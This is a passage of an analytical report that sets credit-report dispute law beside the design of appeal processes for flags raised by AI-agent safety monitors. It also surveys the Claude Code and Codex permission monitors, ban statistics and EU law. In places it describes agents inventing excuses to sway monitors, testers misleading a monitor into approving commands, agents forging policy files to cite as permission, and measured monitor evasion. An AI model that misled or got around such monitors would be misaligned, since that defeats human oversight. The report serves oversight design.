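Two people should label each session independently, with a third to settle disagreements. This matters most for unflagged sessions, where real misbehavior is so rare that labeling mistakes can outnumber it. Suppose one reviewer checks 3,000 unflagged sessions and wrongly labels 1% of the acceptable ones as misbehavior. The reviewer would report about 33 cases that the monitor missed, but only about three would be real, so the monitor's recall would appear far worse than it is. If a second reviewer made equally rare but unrelated mistakes, both would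 mislabel the same acceptable session, on average, less than once across all 3,000 sessions. In practice, both may misread the same ambiguous sessions, so the improvement would be smaller.

Each reviewer should answer two questions separately, what the agent did and whether the rule allowed it, so that the company can distinguish gaps in its records from gaps in its rule. Reviewers should also be able to answer "can't tell." If they judge 140 of 300 flags correct and 130 wrong, and can't decide on the other 30, the company should report that between 43% and 53% of its flags are wrong. Forcing a decision on those 30 would produce a single number but hide the kind of uncertainty that the FTC showed by publishing both of its estimates.

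Unlike random samples, planted cases can reveal how good the reviewers are, because whoever writes the cases knows the answer. Turner and colleagues suggest adding errors to credit reports to test how well consumers spot them, and whether consumers notice errors in their favor as readily as errors that hurt them. Neither they nor the FTC had tried this, so nobody knew how many errors the participants in their studies had overlooked.

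A company could plant two sessions in which the agent deletes branches on the server, one where an earlier message clearly permits it and one where the permission covers only local branches. It should also plant honest failures, because weak monitors often flag them. If reviewers recognize only 40 of 50 planted cases of misbehavior, they have probably missed some in the random samples as well, and the company should lower its estimate of the monitor's recall accordingly.

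The same method can test a dispute process. The company would plant some flags it knows are wrong and some it knows are right, dispute them all, and count how many of each kind the process withdraws. That would show whether a high overturn rate comes from a bad monitor or from reviewers who give in too easily. The reviewers must not be able to recognize the test. In PERC's study, one of the three bureaus could identify the participants. PERC compared that bureau's results with those of the other two and found no noticeable difference. This check is useful, but it depends on some reviewers being unaware of the test.

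Planted cases tend to have clear answers, so reviewers and monitors will probably do better on them than on real sessions. METR noted the same problem with the prompted sabotage in its MALT transcripts. Planted cases are therefore better at exposing a poor process than at confirming a good one. The company also has to keep them out of its published counts of misbehavior.

### Correcting a flag rate

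Sometimes researchers have only the share of sessions that a monitor flagged and an estimate of its error rates from an earlier test. They can then use the formula given earlier for estimating a base rate. Medical researchers call it the Rogan-Gladen correction, after the two who described it in 1978 for screening tests, and write it with specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

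The formula works because the flag rate consists of the misbehavior that the monitor catches and the acceptable sessions that it flags by mistake. Subtracting the mistaken flags leaves the correct ones, and the division then accounts for the misbehavior that the monitor missed.

Suppose a monitor flags 2% of sessions, with 90% recall and 99% specificity. The true rate of misbehavior is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.1%. This result is very sensitive to specificity.

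| Specificity | False positive rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 2% | 0% |

Lowering the specificity from 99% to 98.5% cuts the estimate in half. An error in recall matters much less. If recall were 80% instead of 90%, with specificity at 99%, the estimate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%. If specificity were below 98%, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the error rates don't fit the sessions they're being applied to.

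Few tests measure specificity precisely enough for this. If a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 sessions known to be acceptable, its measured specificity is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The estimated true rate could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.7%. Researchers who can check a sample of the flags should do that instead, because it measures how many flags are wrong in the sessions they care about.

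The correction also assumes that the monitor makes mistakes equally often in both sets of sessions. Auto mode's false positive rate was 0.4% on everyday work and 19.8% on ambiguous requests, so figures from one kind of work can be useless for another. The same problem affects Zhang's survey of coding sessions, where the AI judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public collection. If its recall was 90% and its false positive rate 1%, the true rate was about 1.0%. On Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, the judge flagged almost none, so its false positive rate there was probably no higher than about 0.1%. If that also held for the public collection, the published 1.9% would need little correction. But the public sessions included projects with unusually explicit review rules, which gave the judge both more misbehavior to find and more chances to be wrong. Only labeled flags from that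 collection could show how many were correct.

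## What happens when a credit report is disputed, and where does the process fail?

A consumer who finds a mistake in a credit report can make the credit bureau investigate it, free of charge and usually within 30 days. The bureau must delete or correct any entry it cannot verify. The process tends to fail at verification, because bureaus send most disputes to the lender that supplied the entry, and the lender often checks only the records that produced it.

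### One late payment, step by step

Suppose a cardholder pays her bill on time, but the card company credits the money to another customer's account. Its records then show her payment as 30 days late, and it reports this to the credit bureaus.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets a consumer dispute an entry with any credit bureau that shows it. *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, 15 U.S.C. 1681i, gives the bureau 30 days from receiving the dispute to investigate. Within the first five business days, the bureau must notify the company that supplied the entry. It must also pass on all the relevant information the consumer provided and consider that information itself. If the consumer sends more evidence during the 30 days, such as a bank statement, the bureau can take up to 15 extra days, unless it has already found the entry to be wrong or unverifiable.

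The card company is the furnisher, and its duties are in a separate section, 15 U.S.C. 1681s-2. It must investigate, review everything the bureau forwarded and report back before the bureau's deadline. If it finds the entry wrong or incomplete, it must also tell the other nationwide bureaus that received it.

If the reinvestigation shows that an item is inaccurate or incomplete, or if the bureau cannot verify it, the law requires the bureau to promptly delete or modify the item, as appropriate. The furnisher must also modify the item, delete it or permanently stop reporting it.

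Under this default, a late payment must come off the report if the card company does not answer or says it has lost the records, even if the payment really was late. If the company says it has verified the entry, the entry normally stays. The outcome therefore depends largely on what counts as verifying, which the statute does not define.

A bureau can also avoid most of these steps by deleting the entry within three business days. It then has no duty to notify the card company of the dispute. Deletion can therefore be the cheapest response, whether or not the cardholder is right.

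The bureau must send her the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. It must also tell her she can ask how it reached its decision and which furnisher it contacted. If she loses, she can add a statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Later reports that contain the entry must note that she disputes it and include her statement or a summary, unless the bureau has reasonable grounds to think the statement is frivolous. A loan officer who reads the report will see her side, but the statement doesn't affect her credit score.

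She could instead write directly to the card company. The *Direct disputes* rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of credit reporting, requires her to identify the account, explain what is wrong and include the supporting documents the company reasonably needs. The company then has as long to investigate as a credit bureau would.

A cardholder may sensibly dispute an entry directly with the furnisher, the company that reported it, because that company holds the payment records. But only federal and state officials can enforce the furnisher's duties in a direct dispute. A consumer can sue a furnisher only for mishandling a dispute that came through a bureau, so a cardholder who wants to keep that option has to dispute the entry with a bureau as well.

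### From a letter to a code

According to the CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), consumers contacted the three largest bureaus about 8 million times in 2011 to dispute between 32 and 38 million items. The bureaus settled about 15% of disputes about loans and other accounts themselves and sent the other 85% to furnishers through e-OSCAR, an electronic network they own with a smaller bureau, Innovis.

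e-OSCAR transmitted each dispute as one or two codes from a list of 29. Consumers who filed online picked the codes themselves, and a bureau employee picked them for disputes made by letter or phone. A cardholder's letter might give the date her bank sent the money, a confirmation number and her guess that the company had credited the wrong account. The closest code covers any dispute about an account's status, payment history or payment rating, so it doesn't identify the payment or indicate what might have happened to it.

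The form had room for 255 characters of the consumer's own words, but the bureaus added text to only 26% of the disputes they sent. They generally did not forward documents, so the card company would not have seen her bank statement.

Dispute codes can convey a consumer's claim but not the evidence for it, which the furnisher also needs. The statute requires the bureau to forward "all relevant information", and proof of payment seems clearly relevant to a dispute about a late payment. The bureaus argued that codes were a fair and complete summary of most disputes, and they may have been right about the claims themselves. In a third of disputes in late 2011, consumers said that an account was not theirs, and the list had separate codes for a namesake's debt, a stolen identity and an ex-spouse's account.

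Industry sources gave three reasons for leaving documents out: technical limits, privacy and the difficulty of telling whether a document was authentic. The bureaus later added a way to attach them. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB to Investigate Consumer Credit Disputes* describes a later CFPB bulletin that reminded furnishers they had to review whatever the bureaus forwarded. But attaching documents only helps if someone reads them, and in January 2025 the CFPB found that Equifax had ignored documents and evidence that consumers sent with their disputes.

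### How a lender can confirm its own mistake

The CFPB's study found that when a dispute reached a furnisher, an employee typically looked up the account in the company's electronic records and chose a response that matched them. In the cardholder's case, the company credited the payment to someone else, so its records show it as late. The credit report matches those records, so the employee marks the entry as verified.

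This check compares two copies of the same information, so it can find a mistake made after the lender recorded the payment, but not one in the lender's own record.

| What went wrong | Does the lender's record agree with the report? | What could reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The report shows a payment as late that the lender recorded as on time | No | The lender's account record |
| The lender credited the payment to another customer | Yes | The consumer's bank statement, or the lender's record of incoming money |
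| The bureau put a namesake's debt in the file | Usually | A full comparison of name, address, birth date and Social Security number |
| A thief opened the account | Yes | The original application |
| An employee agreed to postpone the payment but made no note of it | Yes | A letter or a recording of the call |

The CFPB warned about the third case in particular. If a bureau confuses two people with similar details and puts one person's debt in the other's file, the furnisher is very likely to confirm the entry, because the debt is real and the furnisher's records describe it correctly.

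For disputes about court judgments and tax liens, the bureaus or a contractor checked the original record at the court or government office. The contractor said it could find the record and respond in 99.5% of cases, usually within five business days. Checking the original avoided the problem of comparing copies, but it often didn't address the consumer's dispute. In 60% to 70% of the requests the contractor received, the consumer had said the record belonged to someone else. The contractor did not examine that claim. It reported whether the record had changed, and the bureau remained responsible for deciding whose record it was.

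Dispute results are weak evidence of how often this happens. In a 120-day period that the CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, described to the CFPB, furnishers verified 22% of disputed items as accurate, modified 61% and deleted about 13%. The bureaus changed or removed another 4% because the furnisher had not replied in time. Consumers did not necessarily win the 78% of disputes that led to a change or deletion. Many large furnishers automatically updated an account with its latest balance whenever a dispute arrived, and the CDIA's figures count this as a modification even if the cardholder's report still showed the same late payment.

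Bureaus now delete a smaller share of disputed items by default. In 2002, they deleted 16% because no furnisher had replied, four times the later share.

### Volume, repeat filings and frivolous disputes

Consumer advocates blame the dispute process's failures on the bureaus' deference to furnishers. In *Making Sense of Consumer Credit Reports*, Wu (2012) told a Senate subcommittee that the system was "broken" and utterly failed to meet the law's requirements. Wu testified for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers. Advocates told the CFPB that the bureaus gave more weight to a furnisher's answer than to the consumer's claim and did not independently check the furnisher's records.

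The bureaus replied that they relied on furnishers to meet their own legal duties. This approach has a practical case, because a bureau handles millions of disputes and has no payment records of its own, so the furnisher is often the only party that could settle a dispute quickly. But the furnisher also made the entry and may be owed the money, so it has little reason to look hard for its own mistakes.

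The industry also argues that many disputes are insincere. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, accuses credit-repair firms, which charge consumers to improve their credit reports, of using bots and boilerplate text to erase accurate history for a subscription fee. These firms can exploit the default by sending more disputes, which makes missed deadlines more likely. Repeat filings are also common. One bureau told the CFPB that it did not forward about 16% of its disputes because the consumer had recently made an identical one and the furnisher had already verified the data.

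The law lets a bureau stop a reinvestigation if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant, for instance because the consumer has not provided enough information. The bureau must then tell the consumer within five business days, give its reasons and say what information it would need, so that the consumer can correct the problem and try again.

The rule lets a furnisher reject a direct dispute that is substantially the same as an earlier one, but only if the furnisher has already met its legal duties on the earlier one and the consumer has added no new supporting information. The furnisher can also refuse any direct dispute that it reasonably believes came from a credit-repair organization or was on a form that one supplied. The section of the law on disputes filed with bureaus contains no such exclusion.

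Each exception can also block a valid claim. The exclusion for credit-repair firms applies even when a firm's complaint is true. The exception for repeat disputes assumes that the first one was investigated properly. If a cardholder sent her bank statement with her first letter and the card company checked only its own records, she may have nothing new to add when she writes again. The company can't legally dismiss her second dispute if its first investigation fell short of the law. But the company itself decides whether it did, and she can't sue the company over a direct dispute.

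### What counts as a reasonable investigation

The statute requires bureaus to conduct a "reasonable" reinvestigation and leaves the details to the courts. In Cushman v. Trans Union (1997), a college student told TransUnion about fraudulent credit card accounts that someone had opened in her name. The bureau asked the card issuers whether its information matched their records, and kept the accounts in her file because it did.

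The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a credit bureau must do more than repeat what its source says. Its duty to look beyond the source depends partly on whether it has reason to consider the source unreliable, and partly on how the cost of checking compares with the possible harm to the consumer. TransUnion paid its investigators $7.50 an hour and expected ten investigations an hour, or 75 cents each. The court said a jury could find this too little to spend.

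Johnson v. MBNA (2004) applied similar reasoning to a furnisher. After a man filed for bankruptcy, MBNA, a bank, told his wife that she owed the roughly $17,000 balance on a credit card. She replied that she was only an authorized user and had never applied for the card. The bank's employees checked her details against its computer system, which listed her as responsible, and verified the debt without looking for the original application. MBNA argued that a brief review of its records was enough because the law requires furnishers to conduct "an investigation", not a reasonable one.

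The Fourth Circuit disagreed and upheld a verdict for the consumer. MBNA also said it no longer had the application, but a jury could conclude that a proper search would have revealed this, and that the bank should then have told the bureaus it could not conclusively verify the debt.

More recent rulings have clarified when a furnisher's investigation is sufficient. In Suluki v. Credit One Bank (2025), a woman said her mother had opened a credit card in her name. The bank investigated several times and concluded that the account was the daughter's. The Second Circuit ruled for the bank, finding that no reasonable investigation would have led to a different result. The court explained that an investigation must be reasonable but need not be perfect, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Second Circuit Explains Reasonable Investigation Standard in Identity Theft Case Under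 FCRA* (2025).

Courts also increasingly ask whether the alleged mistake was "objectively and readily verifiable". A survey by the law firm Troutman (2026) describes an emerging general rule that neither furnishers nor bureaus are liable for failing to correct a mistake that doesn't meet this test. In Roberts v. Carter-Young, a debt collector responded to a tenant's dispute by asking the former landlord whether the debt existed. A lower court dismissed the tenant's case because it raised a legal question rather than a factual one. The Fourth Circuit (2025) reversed the dismissal. It refused to exclude legal disputes as a category and asked instead whether the collector could have objectively and readily verified the answer.

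In July 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *Ward v. National Credit Systems*, a case in which a jury had awarded $500,000 for emotional distress after a debt collector's investigation. The court held that a consumer who sues over a poor investigation must prove that the disputed information was inaccurate and that the company that supplied it could have objectively and readily verified the inaccuracy.

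That requirement is hard to reconcile with the default for unverifiable entries. Suppose the card company and the cardholder's bank have both lost the records, so nobody can establish whether she paid on time. The statute requires the company to delete or modify the entry or stop reporting it. But if the company refuses and she sues, she would have to prove that the entry was wrong, which is impossible without the records. Missing evidence may therefore count against the consumer under the test in *Ward*, whereas the missing application in *Johnson* counted against the bank.

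The CFPB (2023) had tried to prevent this result by filing a brief in support of Suluki. It argued that a furnisher must delete whatever it cannot verify and that the lower court had overlooked this duty. A consumer can still benefit if a furnisher deletes unverifiable information voluntarily or a regulator makes it do so, but she may not be able to enforce the duty herself.

### Enforcement and complaints in 2025 and 2026

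The CFPB brought two major cases over dispute handling in January 2025, days before a change of administration. Equifax settled for $15 million. The order criticized Equifax's flawed processes and "excessive deference to furnishers", and the agency found that Equifax had sent consumers confusing and conflicting letters about the results of their disputes. Orrick's *CFPB fines credit reporting agency $15M for alleged violations* (2025) notes that the order also faulted Equifax's reliance on e-OSCAR and internal systems that limited how consumers could describe their disputes. The bureaus had defended the codes in 2012, but the regulator still considered them part of the problem in 2025.

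The court has not ruled on the allegations in the other case, against Experian. The CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, alleges that Experian routinely just forwarded disputes and carried out the furnisher's answers, even when it had evidence that the furnisher was unreliable. It also accuses Experian of failing to delete unverified information and of letting deleted entries return. A judge dismissed the case in August 2025 because of a time limit on some of the claims, not their merits, but allowed the CFPB to amend its complaint. The judge let the amended case proceed in October, and by mid-2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence. Martinez, reporting for Reuters in August 2025, described the case as one of the few CFPB lawsuits that the Trump administration had not abandoned.

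The administration also withdrew most of the agency's guidance, which leaves more enforcement to consumers' lawsuits. Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that federal consumer protection cases reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes.

Complaints to the CFPB have risen much faster. A complaint, unlike a dispute, asks the regulator to step in, but many people use the complaint system for both. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the agency received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. About 88% concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. In 2019 the agency received about 150,000 complaints on that subject.

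In June 2026 the CFPB attributed the increase to credit-repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that file on a person's behalf, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. It did not estimate how much each contributed. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) rejects the industry's claim that credit-repair firms explain the numbers. It cites the CFPB's 2024 observation that only about 3% of credit reporting complaints were flagged for a possible unauthorized third party.

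That 3% doesn't settle the argument, because it leaves out firms that had the consumer's permission, people who copied an influencer's template, and unauthorized filings that nobody noticed, and it predates the record volume of 2025. Even a complaint written by software can be correct. The three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with "non-monetary relief", which can mean a corrected report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. But the CFPB found that companies had applied the label inconsistently, so the agency's data can't show how many complaints were valid. The CDIA's 61% can't show how many disputes were valid for much the same reason.

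The CFPB has responded by making it harder to complain. People who create an online account must now confirm an email address and a mobile phone number. The complaint page tells them to dispute an entry with the bureau first and then wait 45 days, Banking Dive reports, and the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the bureau reports that the consumer skipped this step. This gives the bureau a say in whether a complaint against it goes ahead. The CFPB is also considering a new category for complaints from people who seem to be abusing the system. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the agency has not explained how it would recognize abuse.

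Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether these changes keep out bad complaints or good ones. ProPublica's *Dispatches* reported in September 2026 that the CFPB would no longer publish complaints in consumers' own words. Unlike a count of complaints, those accounts could show how an investigation had gone wrong.

### Failures that a process for AI flags should avoid

The easiest mistake to repeat would be answering a dispute by rerunning the same monitor on the same transcript. If the monitor flagged a branch deletion because it wasn't given the team policy that allowed it, a second run would produce the same flag, just as checking the card company's database confirmed the late payment. Rerunning the monitor is useful only for finding random errors.

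Checking the original log is better, but only if the log bears on the dispute. It can prove that someone deleted the branches. If the operator says a colleague's agent deleted them using a shared access key, confirming the deletion doesn't settle the dispute, just as finding a court judgment doesn't show that it belongs to the consumer disputing it.

A form for disputing flags will probably need categories such as "the action was authorized" or "the event did not happen", because they help a company sort cases. The form should also pass the supporting evidence to the reviewer. In the branch example, that evidence is the policy itself. If the form has no place to attach the policy, or the reviewer's screen doesn't show it, the reviewer will search the same transcript as the monitor and won't find the policy there either.

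The company also has to record what each dispute changed. It might correct a false explanation but keep the flag, lower the flag's severity, or withdraw it. If it counts all of these as "modified", the operator may believe the flag is gone when it isn't, and the published figures will have the same defect as the CDIA's. Flags that the company withdraws because it missed a deadline need their own category, since nobody has decided whether they were wrong.

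An operator could have an agent dispute every flag with almost no effort, so AI companies should expect the volume problem that the CFPB describes. Rejecting duplicates is reasonable, but only after someone has examined the evidence in the first dispute. Otherwise a careless first review would prevent the evidence from ever being properly examined. Rejecting disputes because software wrote them would also exclude valid claims, since many operators will use AI to assemble the relevant logs.

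Finally, companies should look for patterns across disputes. In 2012 the CFPB found that the bureaus did not appear to regularly measure dispute rates for individual furnishers, although an unusually high rate could point to a faulty process at that furnisher. Likewise, a single badly written rule in a monitor could produce thousands of similar false positives. If reviewers handle each dispute separately, they may correct the flags for the few operators who object while the monitor keeps making the same mistake with everyone else.

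## Who should be able to contest a flag, and who must prove what?

Anyone affected by a flag should be able to contest it, and a company that wants to impose a lasting penalty should have to show that the misbehavior happened. Each credit file belongs to one consumer, so it is clear who may dispute an entry, but a flag on an AI agent can affect the person who typed the request, the employer that pays for the account and the company that built the model. Each knows something the others don't.

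### Four possible contestants

The user who gave the instructions is the obvious person to dispute a flag based on a misreading of them. If a monitor flags an agent for deleting branches on the server, the user can point to the message that asked for it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes rules that a user can override from rules that nobody can override in conversation. A user can clear a "soft" rule by describing the exact action, so "force-push this branch" is enough but "clean up the repo" is not. A "hard" rule blocks the action whatever the user wants, so proving that they wanted it doesn't help someone dispute the flag, though they could still win by showing that the agent did something else.

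When the user is an employee, the operator is usually the employer. It has the team policies, the list of trusted servers and the account contract, so it is in the best position to dispute a flag about permission or a penalty on the whole account. But its interests can conflict with the employee's. If two colleagues share an access key and a flag names the wrong one, the employer may prefer to accept the flag and keep the account. Anyone named in a flag should therefore be able to dispute it without the operator's consent. Similarly, when Anthropic puts an organization on hold because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

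The model's developer has a reason to contest flags when they are used to calculate a published rate of misbehavior. If outside researchers report that a model cheats in 2% of sessions, no user loses an account, and the developer may be the only party that wants to check the cases. But the developer benefits from a lower rate, so it should have to identify the transcripts it considers misjudged and explain why. If the developer also runs the monitor, it would be disputing its own flags, and a random sample with independent labels would reveal more than its objections would. Such a sample would also be more useful in training, where no user sees the flags.

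The agent has no legal standing, but it took every step in the transcript and may have information that would show a flag is wrong. The operator can bring the dispute and submit the agent's account as evidence.

People can't dispute a flag they don't know about. A useful notice would identify the action, the rule, the consequence and how to object. If an agent is flagged for deleting a branch, for example, the operator needs to know which branch and which rule the flag is based on to decide what evidence to send. The company can provide both facts without describing how its monitor works. It has a reason to keep its detection methods secret, because someone misusing an agent could use the details to avoid the next flag.

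### What happens after a block

In auto mode's original design, from March 2026, the agent received the monitor's reason with each denial. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in most sessions that reason is now the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier", because the monitor scores the action's severity instead of writing an explanation. Neither the agent nor the user can tell from this phrase which permission was missing.

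When Claude Code's monitor denies an action, the user gets a notification and can find the action in a list of recent denials. For shell commands, the list shows the agent's description of the command, so the user has to open the transcript to see the command itself. If the monitor produces no verdict, for instance because the software cannot read its answer, Claude Code denies the action without a notification or a list entry.

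Repeated blocks still bring in the user, but they no longer end an unattended run. According to the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action. This keeps a few wrong blocks from ending a long job, but the operator may discover them only when the work comes back incomplete. An operator who wants to know sooner can attach a program that runs at each denial. Anthropic also allows this program to tell the agent that it may retry.

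In Codex, the reviewer explains each denial to the agent, which must not use a workaround to reach the same outcome. OpenAI reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials in OpenAI's internal use.

When an agent responds to a flag by changing course, it can continue its task, but nobody decides whether the flag was wrong, so the flag has not been disputed. Suppose an agent tries to upload a file to the company's own server, and the monitor blocks this as a data leak because it doesn't recognize the server. The agent saves the file locally and finishes the task. The user may never notice, but the attempted leak stays in the log, and anyone who later counts flags will count it as misbehavior. The monitor will probably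 block the next upload too.

Overriding a flag doesn't resolve a dispute over it, which would have to end in a decision about whether that particular flag was correct. Claude Code users can retry a denied action with manual approval, and Codex users can approve a single retry. Their approval shows that they wanted the action, but a hurried user may override a correct flag. Adding a server to the monitor's list of trusted destinations prevents the next false positive but leaves the old flag in the log. Anthropic also asks users to report false positives through a feedback command, which can help it improve the monitor.

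When a mistaken block leads only to one retry, a formal dispute would take more work than the retry. An operator needs a ruling when someone stores the flag, counts it or uses it against an account. Until there is a ruling, the agent should respect the block, even if it is mistaken. If agents could get blocks lifted by arguing repeatedly, the monitor would stop very little.

### What AI companies publish about bans and appeals

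A banned user has much more reason to appeal than someone whose agent had to retry. The percentages are calculated from totals for three half-years in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), a later Anthropic update, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
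| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and the overturn rate tripled, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban, or the mix of bans may have changed. The totals include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country and for other breaches of Anthropic's terms, so they don't show how many bans began with a flag on an agent.

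The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of bans in the first half of 2026, but they don't show how many bans were wrong. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That estimate is probably too high, because someone who opened a hundred accounts to get around a rule has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent users will also have given up without appealing.

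Social media companies reverse a larger share of appealed decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work* gives a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, including partial reversals, based on the largest platforms' reports. These figures cover decisions about posts as well as accounts, so they don't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate.

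OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child safety reports, and links to separate reports under EU law. Individual appeals may not be enough, as a mistake in June 2026 showed. OpenAI acknowledged in a status notice that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. The incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

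A user in the forum thread *Account Deactivated* complained that appeals were failing without explanation despite the known fault. A reply in another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, suggested that one user's appeal might have been processed before the broader fix. If so, a reviewer upheld a suspension that OpenAI's error had caused. The posts don't prove this, because OpenAI may have suspended those users for other reasons. But without an explanation, the users could not tell whether the error had caused their suspensions.

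### What EU law requires now

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some users the right to be told why their account was suspended and to appeal. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information at a user's request (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). A hosting service that suspends an account because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms must give a clear and specific statement of reasons. Article 20, *Internal complaint-handling system*, also requires an internal appeal, but only from online platforms, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022) defines as hosting services that also disseminate users' information to the public.

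An agent working in a private software project does not obviously disseminate anything to the public, so its user may have a right to reasons but not to an appeal under Article 20. Both articles apply to restrictions such as a suspended account or the loss of part of a service. They probably don't cover a single blocked command, and they don't cover a logged flag that restricts no one.

The companies also say the DSA has limited reach over their products. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalog of custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not Codex. The letter also says users can challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20.

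In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings tougher obligations (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). ChatGPT search had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*), above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). But the classification concerns search and does not by itself give users of coding agents a right to appeal.

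The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may help more. Article 22 restricts a company's use of solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A developer who loses an account needed for paid work has a stronger claim to a "significant" effect than one whose agent had to retry a command. A company that employs developers cannot use Article 22 itself, because the right belongs to individuals.

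A proposed package of changes to EU digital law would weaken Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change. The existing article still applies, because member states agreed on their negotiating position only in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Should the agent's explanation count?

An agent can supply facts that the monitor never received. If the monitor blocks it from cancelling a computing job that the user never named, the agent might explain that earlier in the session it read a colleague's message asking for the cancellation. If that is true, the flag may be wrong, and an operator who wasn't watching might not know.

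An agent can be persuasive even when it is wrong. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from the monitor because the agent could invent plausible excuses, such as that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Advani's AI judges showed a similar weakness when they accepted agents' confident reports of success.

The monitor in OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the monitor into approving commands, but not whether the agent's messages were responsible. Anthropic's test doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's messages either, because it added them and the tool results together, and either could have made its monitor worse.

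A dispute process could consider an agent's explanation only if it points to evidence that a reviewer can check. "The user obviously wanted a full cleanup" would not count, but "The user's second message names these four branches, and I deleted only those" would, because a reviewer can compare the message with the deletions. The reviewer would then judge that evidence rather than how well the agent argues.

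In places, Claude Code's auto mode already lets the monitor judge an action without relying on the agent's claims. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks for such changes itself and shows the monitor the result. The monitor blocks a forced deletion if the agent hasn't stated the target in a form the monitor can read, and the agent can clear the block by writing out the exact path. Operators can also attach notes to the result of a tool call, and the monitor treats those notes as coming from the application.

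Checkable evidence can still mislead. An agent could write a policy file and then cite it, so evidence of permission should predate the action and come from a source that the agent cannot edit. Anthropic's auto mode takes similar precautions. It ignores monitor settings stored in the project folder, because the project's own files could otherwise grant new permissions, and by default it blocks the agent from writing to session transcripts. An agent could also cite a real message that allowed a deletion and leave out a later one that withdrew permission, so the reviewer has to read the rest of the conversation as well.

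This rule excludes claims about the agent's state of mind, such as that it believed its target was simulated, because a reviewer cannot check them. That may penalize some honest mistakes unfairly. The operator should instead submit anything checkable in the agent's instructions or surroundings that indicated a simulation. If the transcript is too long to search by hand, a separate model could look for such evidence, much as GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the agent's defense in each of Zhang's severe cases.

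### Who has to produce evidence, and who has to persuade?

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. The party with the duty to persuade loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how convincing the evidence must be.

Whoever holds a piece of evidence should have to produce it.

| Claim in the dispute | Who should produce evidence | Example |
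|---|---|---|
| The event did not happen | Company that raised the flag | Log of the agent's commands |
| Someone permitted the action | Operator | Team policy or a manager's message |
| Someone else was responsible | Both | Company's access records, operator's list of people with the key |
| The agent failed honestly | Whoever has the full transcript and files | Final state of the task, so that a reviewer can recalculate the score |

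The company will not always have the log. Codex, for example, stores the transcripts of Auto-review sessions in a folder on the user's computer by default. In that case, the operator may have to produce the evidence for or against the flag.

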